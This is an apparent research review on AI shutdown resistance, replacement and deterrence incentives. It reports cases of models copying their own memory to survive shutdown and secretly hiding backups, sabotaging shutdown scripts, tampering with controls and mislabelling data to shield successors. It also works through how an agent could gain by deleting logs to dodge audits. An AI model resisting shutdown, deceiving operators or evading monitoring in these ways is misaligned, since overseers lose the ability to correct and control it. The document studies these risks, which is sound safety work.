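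Lynch and colleagues found a recent model that tried to survive a shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro was running as an agent with instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wind up its work, it copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make further copies. The operator then told it to remove the backup. It deleted the visible request but secretly made another copy. This is one transcript from a search for bad behavior, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this. The agent could also partly avert the shutdown, since a copy of its memory might let it continue elsewhere.

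### Unfinished tasks and unclear orders

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), models working through a series of maths problems were warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script, and some of them sabotaged the script.

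Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, so a model told to solve all the problems might treat the script as an obstacle rather than a legitimate command. In their test, which Thorstad also discusses, the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

Palisade then repeated its own test with instructions that put shutdown above everything else. Resistance fell in most models but did not disappear, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Perez also notes that most models resisted more when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally carries the most authority of a model's instructions. This doesn't fit either explanation neatly. If ambiguity were the whole problem, a more authoritative order should have reduced resistance.

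In both versions, the shutdown threatened unfinished work, so a model could have resisted without caring about its own future. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to separate such motives with more ordinary tasks. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's computing credits without approval or tampering with the controls that would shut down a machine. They ran ten models through eight versions of each task, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86.

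Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs. Telling models that success was critical made no difference, and adding language about their continued existence did not raise the rate. This suggests that the blackmail rates in Anthropic's study depended heavily on the lack of any other way out. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also compared permitted shortcuts that helped with the task to ones that didn't. Models used the unhelpful ones 7.6 percentage points less often, as one would expect if they needed something to gain.

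*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent test, inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work. Seven models received 63,000 such requests and could check a digital signature to confirm who had sent each one. They failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model on any set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3%.

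Unclear authority again made a large difference. Without the signature check, Claude Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some of the increase may have been sensible caution. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised stop requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Claude Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

Models also kept working after confirming that a request was genuine, and often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. They complied most often when the message said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. This fits the idea that they had kept working to protect the unfinished task, since finishing it no longer had any value. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether models try to prevent a shutdown request from being sent.

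### How training changes a model's stake

A model's attitude to shutdown can change even when nobody intends it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behavior in unexpected ways. The search found 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, and each dataset increased one of eight behaviors, including resistance to shutdown.

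In a sample of 64 of these datasets, 67% increased resistance to shutdown, although Ye and colleagues had selected only eight of the 64 for that purpose. They suggest that the extra training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with a disclaimer or a standard refusal, and that some of its new answers favoured resistance. The search used a very small model, the increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. The models only answered questions and had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with.

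Developers can also train the attitude deliberately. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that argue against shutdown because it would mean losing unfinished work, working relationships and knowledge of the user. The training carried over to 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one, the model argued strongly to keep running but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

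Researchers can test whether a model has a stake in its own survival without giving it any means of escape. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test in which a model judges a proposed software upgrade, sometimes as the system in use and sometimes as the proposed replacement. If the model invents drawbacks to switching when it is the system in use, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it is the replacement, it is probably favouring its own survival.

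Some models act to protect the behavior of later models. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the instructions said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the instructions said that the other label would be used this way, it gave the wrong label only 3.3% of the time. In one case it wrote about "training future versions of me". The transcripts concerned mass surveillance and the distress of AI systems, which Claude models may care about especially. But the result suggests that a model facing certain replacement might still have a stake in how its developer trains the successor.

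### An experiment with unconditional replacement

No published experiment appears to have told models that they will be replaced whatever they do, then given them a chance to commit misconduct that cannot prevent it. Such an experiment could use the same misconduct as *Instrumental Choices*, an unapproved transfer of computing credits. Auditors would check half of all transfers overnight, and the next morning the operators would replace any agent that had been caught.

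The experiment would vary whether a replacement was already scheduled for that morning. In the avertable version, the operators plan to replace the agent because its account has run out of credits, so a transfer that escapes the audit would save it. In the unconditional version, the agent's licence expires and nothing can extend it. The experiment would also vary whether the credits help the agent finish its assigned task or have no other use. Another version would guarantee that the agent keeps running even if the auditors catch it.

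The table gives predictions for an agent that values continuing to run and responds to incentives.

| Replacement | Chance of replacement without a transfer → with one | Credits have no other use | Credits finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None scheduled | 0% → 50% | Almost no transfers | Few transfers |
| Avertable | 100% → 50% | Some transfers | Most transfers |
| Unconditional | 100% → 100% | Almost no transfers | More than with none scheduled |
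| Ruled out by a guarantee | 0% → 0% | Almost no transfers | Same as unconditional |

The main question is whether transfers that finish the task become more common when replacement changes from unscheduled to unconditional. If they do, the threat of replacement may have been restraining the agent. If Kolt is right that AI agents lack the self-interest that such threats depend on, the rate should stay the same.

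A rise in transfers could also come from the bad news, for example if the agent starts acting like a doomed character in a story. The guarantee would help rule this out, because it removes the deterrent without any bad news. If the agent makes more transfers under unconditional replacement than under the guarantee, something besides lost deterrence is contributing. Transfers that neither finish the task nor avert the replacement would also suggest another cause, since the agent would have no apparent reason to make them.

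The version in which the agent can avert replacement and has no other use for the credits would test whether it has any stake in continuing. If it makes no transfers there, it may not value continuing, or its aversion to misconduct may outweigh that value. If unconditional replacement had no effect on such an agent, we could infer little about a system with a stronger wish to continue.

These comparisons test whether the threat of replacement deters misconduct in general. Testing marginal deterrence also requires a choice between lesser and worse misconduct. The agent could take a few credits from an idle account to finish part of the task, or take many from the payroll account to finish all of it. If auditors caught it, the operators would suspend it for a day for the smaller transfer and replace it for the larger one. If the agent were going to be replaced the next morning regardless, neither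 penalty would deter it. Marginal deterrence predicts that, among agents that take credits, a larger share would then take them from the payroll account. Counting all transfers would measure the participation effect separately.

The agents would have to believe what they read, and some models in Anthropic's study did not. Researchers could ask each agent afterwards how likely it thought its replacement was. They would also have to make clear that the developer had already finished training the successor, so the agent's conduct could not affect the successor.

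The experiment would need many more runs than Anthropic's. Suppose 5% of agents misbehave when no replacement is scheduled. With 100 runs of each version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the true rate when one is scheduled were at least about 17%. Detecting a rise to 8% with the same reliability would take about 1,050 runs of each version.

Recent Claude models might produce almost no misconduct in any version, which would make the comparison uninformative. Researchers could therefore include models trained to value their continued operation, as in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. This would test whether a fixed replacement date changes how those models behave, but not whether ordinary models value their continued operation.

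## Leaving an AI system something to lose or gain

A developer that wants its AI systems to have something left to lose could make replacement less final. It could also punish small offences lightly and keep replacement for serious ones. The opposite approach is to build systems with no wish to continue, so that they have no reason to resist replacement.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

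In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company that still has them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to record its preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

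One of Anthropic's reasons was safety, because in tests some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company still retires models, because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before requests to the old model fail.

Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it remains available to paying users. When Anthropic interviewed it, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", so it now has a blog. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

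The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's 2025 promises went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, was asked whether his company would ever take a similar approach to protecting its models' welfare. He answered "Not while I'm around", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

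Anthropic's promise to keep weights doesn't depend on how a model behaves, so it gives a model no reason to behave well. But it can make replacement less bad for the model, which weakens the motive to resist. Suppose that continuing to run is worth 100 to a system, and that having its weights in storage is worth 30, because somebody may run it again. The system will certainly be replaced unless it resists, and resistance works 40% of the time. The operators notice every failed attempt, and they catch half of all other misconduct.

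| What happens to the weights | Value to the system if it behaves | Value if it resists | Gain from resisting | Cost of other misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company deletes them | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Company always keeps them | 30 | 58 | 28 | 0 |
| Company keeps them only if the system behaves | 30 | 40 | 10 | 15 |

Anthropic's policy corresponds to the middle row. Only the policy in the last row restores a deterrent against other misconduct, and it leaves the least to gain from resisting. If good conduct could still prevent replacement, always keeping the weights would weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, misconduct raised the chance of replacement from 10% to 55%. If the weights are always kept, the system loses 70 instead of 100 when it is replaced, so the expected loss from misconduct falls from 45 to 31.5.

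Deleting the weights of models that misbehave has serious drawbacks. Many copies of a model run at once from the same weights. Suppose there are a thousand copies, each with a 1% chance of misbehaving, and the operators catch half of those that do. The chance that they catch none of the other 999 is below 1%, so each copy can expect deletion whatever it does. Deletion also destroys evidence, and the models that misbehaved are probably the ones researchers most need to study.

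Severe penalties might also make other AI systems less willing to report misconduct, much as families may hesitate to report a relative who could face execution. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent concern for models from their own family than for others. A model with that tendency might cover for another copy of itself if the penalty were deletion.

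A developer could avoid some of these problems by keeping all weights and making only continued use depend on conduct. Opus 3 is a near example. Anthropic chose to keep it in use partly because users loved it, but also cited its honesty and the fact that it was the company's most aligned model when released. Without a promise that other well-behaved models will get the same treatment, this choice gives them little incentive to behave well.

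The value of 30 is also uncertain. If a system's successor has the opposite goal, as in some of Anthropic's blackmail tests, stored weights do nothing for the old goal while the successor is running. A system that cared only about that goal would value preservation only if it expected someone to run it again.

### Promises a system cannot check

A system usually cannot confirm that its developer will keep a promise. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's interview answers may depend on how much it trusts the company. Researchers also routinely tell models false stories to test them, so a model has good reason to doubt a genuine offer. If the system in the last row of the table thinks the company is only one-third likely to keep its word, the stored weights are worth 10 to it instead of 30, and the deterrent falls from 15 to 5.

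*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that people can verifiably complete soon, without relying on long-term commitments. For example, an agent that reports a security flaw could receive extra computing time for its task the same day. Such deals suit a system with a fixed replacement date because it can receive the reward before then.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AI systems that are secretly working against their developers. The developer would offer such a system something of value to reveal this and cooperate, and could use what it learned to help prevent later takeover attempts by more dangerous systems. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the proposal, explains in *Linkpost* (2025) that such deals suit systems too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. If a takeover is worth 1,000 to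 a system and has a 2% chance of success, any offer worth more than 20 is better than attempting it. At a 50% chance, the offer would have to exceed 500.

Such payments could reward threats. If a company pays only systems that confess to hostile goals, a harmless system can earn money by pretending to have them, and a system that seems more dangerous can demand more. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Making deals with early schemers* replies that buying off some systems would take only a tiny share of the future's resources, because beyond a certain point more resources are worth little to them. Even small payments, however, could give systems a reason to invent or exaggerate threats.

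A better approach is to reward things that a threat can't produce, such as evidence that researchers can check or a long record of good conduct, and to offer harmless systems the same terms. A false confession would then earn nothing. But if the offer doesn't increase with how dangerous a system is, it may be too small to satisfy the most dangerous ones.

### Small penalties for small offences

When an AI system misbehaves, operators might first take away its permission to spend money or use the internet, and withdraw the system itself only for serious or repeated offences.

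Suppose an agent has used another team's computing credits without approval, and it can lower its chance of being caught from 50% to 30% by deleting a log. Suppose also that the operators would replace it for either offence, and that replacement counts as a loss of 100 for the agent. Its expected loss is then 50 if it leaves the log alone and 30 if it deletes the log. The agent benefits from committing the worse offence, like the robber who kills a witness.

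Now suppose the operators respond to the misuse of credits alone with restrictions that amount to a loss of 10 for the agent. Its expected loss is then 5 if it leaves the log intact and still 30 if it deletes the log, so deletion adds 25. But the agent will now misuse credits whenever it gains more than 5. Restrictions that amount to a loss of 50 would be a better compromise, because they would deter any misuse worth less than 25 and still make deleting the log slightly worse than leaving it. If the loss were above 60, the agent would again do better to delete the log.

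A scheduled replacement can undo all this, because on the agent's last day, immediate replacement is no worse for the agent than a week of restrictions. To deter it near the end, operators need a penalty that still matters after the replacement date, such as losing the chance of continued use in retirement.

Kolt points out that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical if it does high-stakes work. Operators are more likely to carry out a small penalty, which makes the threat more credible. Restrictions also prevent harm directly, even if the agent has no self-interest that a penalty could affect. For example, removing an agent's ability to spend money stops it from misspending. The main danger is that operators treat an early warning of serious misalignment as a minor offence and leave the system running.

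Existing rules give operators little guidance on graduated responses. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

Perez also describes a case of gradual restoration. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages by July 1, after the company trained a filter that blocked the bypass. The developer had to earn the restoration, so the case provides no evidence of how a model would respond to the same incentive.

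Developers sometimes justify releasing a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument that it is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers safety arguments based on incentives fairly practical, because they usually involve changing a system's environment instead of inventing new technology. But it rates their maximum strength as only weak to moderate, since it is hard to justify assumptions about what an AI system wants. An argument that operators can control a system has to show that they would catch misconduct almost every time, whereas an incentive argument only has to show that they would catch it often enough to deter a system with the motives the developers expect. If misconduct is worth 20 to a system and being replaced would be a loss of 100, catching it more than 20% of the time is enough. But if the developers are wrong and misconduct is worth 80, they would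 have to catch it more than 80% of the time.

### A system that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown a system's main goal. A system too weak to reach its off switch would do useful work as its second choice, but a dangerously capable one would turn itself off.

The system would run inside two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one within the other. Developers would make the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough that a system with any worrying ability could get out of it. They would put the off switch just outside the inner one. If they worry about the system reaching the open internet, they can set up a web page that shuts the system down when it visits. If they worry that it could manipulate people, they can let it out of the inner sandbox when it solves puzzles about what people think,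 as long as the puzzles are easier than real manipulation.

Conitzer sketches a proof that this could work. To simplify it, suppose capability is a single number, and systems can reach the switch at 60 and become dangerous at 80. After testing a system at 50, the developers build one at 70. It turns itself off immediately, so they stop building stronger systems and nobody builds one at 80. The proof fails if the developers jump from 50 to 90, or if the system at 70 has a reason to wait. It also fails if they respond to the shutdown by making the switch harder to reach, which Conitzer considers a real risk. Real systems also have many abilities, and the developers would have to anticipate every dangerous one.

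A system that wants to be shut down might misbehave to get itself replaced. For example, a customer service agent that can't get out of its sandbox might insult customers until somebody turns it off. If continuing to run is worth −100 to the system and being replaced is worth 0, misconduct that raises the chance of replacement from 10% to 55% is worth 45. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate Thornley's result that an agent that prefers to have its shutdown button pressed will try to get it pressed.

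In another version of Conitzer's proposal, the system wants to be shut down, and the developers promise to shut it down if it does its job reasonably well. But they would also have to shut it down if it did serious harm, so the worst misconduct would earn the same reward. A fixed replacement date would also remove the incentive to work, because the system would be shut down anyway. The incentive would remain only if the system wanted to be shut down sooner and good work could bring the date forward.

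Conitzer also worries about what a capable system might do on its way to the switch, such as creating other AI systems to make sure it stays off. People might come to depend on a system that suddenly reaches the switch after years of useful work. A system might also waste time looking for the switch, although Conitzer thinks good design can limit this. Thorstad observes that technical solutions to the shutdown problem sometimes carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make a system much less useful.

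Benavoli and colleagues suggest a less drastic approach, in which a system keeps its ordinary task but ranks obeying a shutdown order above any amount of task success. The task then matters only when the system chooses between equally obedient actions. If obedience earned 1,000 points instead, the system would disobey to finish a task worth 1,001. Under the ranking, the system prefers to shut down when told to and to keep running when told to, so it has no fixed preference for either. They concede that it is hard for a system to learn this ranking from examples of human preferences.

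A system that always obeys shutdown orders could still get more of its task done if nobody gave one, so its designers also have to stop it from influencing whether anyone does. Obedience also doesn't restore any deterrent against other misconduct, since a system could leak confidential files on its last morning and still shut down on request that afternoon.

### The danger of creating a stake

Giving AI agents self-interest so that penalties deter them could also make them harder to stop. Kolt warns that agents designed to value their own freedom might resist shutdown.

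*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) argues that Anthropic is making a mistake by training Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. When Claude expresses the same uncertainty, Suleyman says, it is only repeating its training. He believes that AI systems are not conscious, and that a system trained to think it might have rights could be impossible to control. He also criticises the Opus 3 interview and blog for treating a model as if its preferences mattered.

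One reply is that systems may resist replacement without any such training, as models from several other companies did in Anthropic's blackmail tests. Kolt notes that some researchers expect systems to tend to resist shutdown even if nobody designs them to. This suggests that promises to preserve models did not create the problem, but they could still make it worse.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that Anthropic's promises make its models cling to existence. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer Claude models object to retirement much less than older ones do, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the promises had that effect. However, Anthropic has said that it needs to train models to respond more positively to such situations, so the promises may have had no effect at all. Fiora Starlight suspects that the newer models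 have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company.

Suleyman also points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people had violated their rights. The agents were already dangerous without that belief. Suleyman says the coordinating agents told another agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The threat of replacement would not deter an agent willing to accept that.

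The warnings from Kolt and Suleyman apply most strongly to teaching a system to value its survival when it doesn't already. A developer could first test whether a model values its survival, for example with the software-upgrade test described earlier. If it doesn't, the developer can still restrict its permissions after misconduct and has no need to train it to fear replacement.
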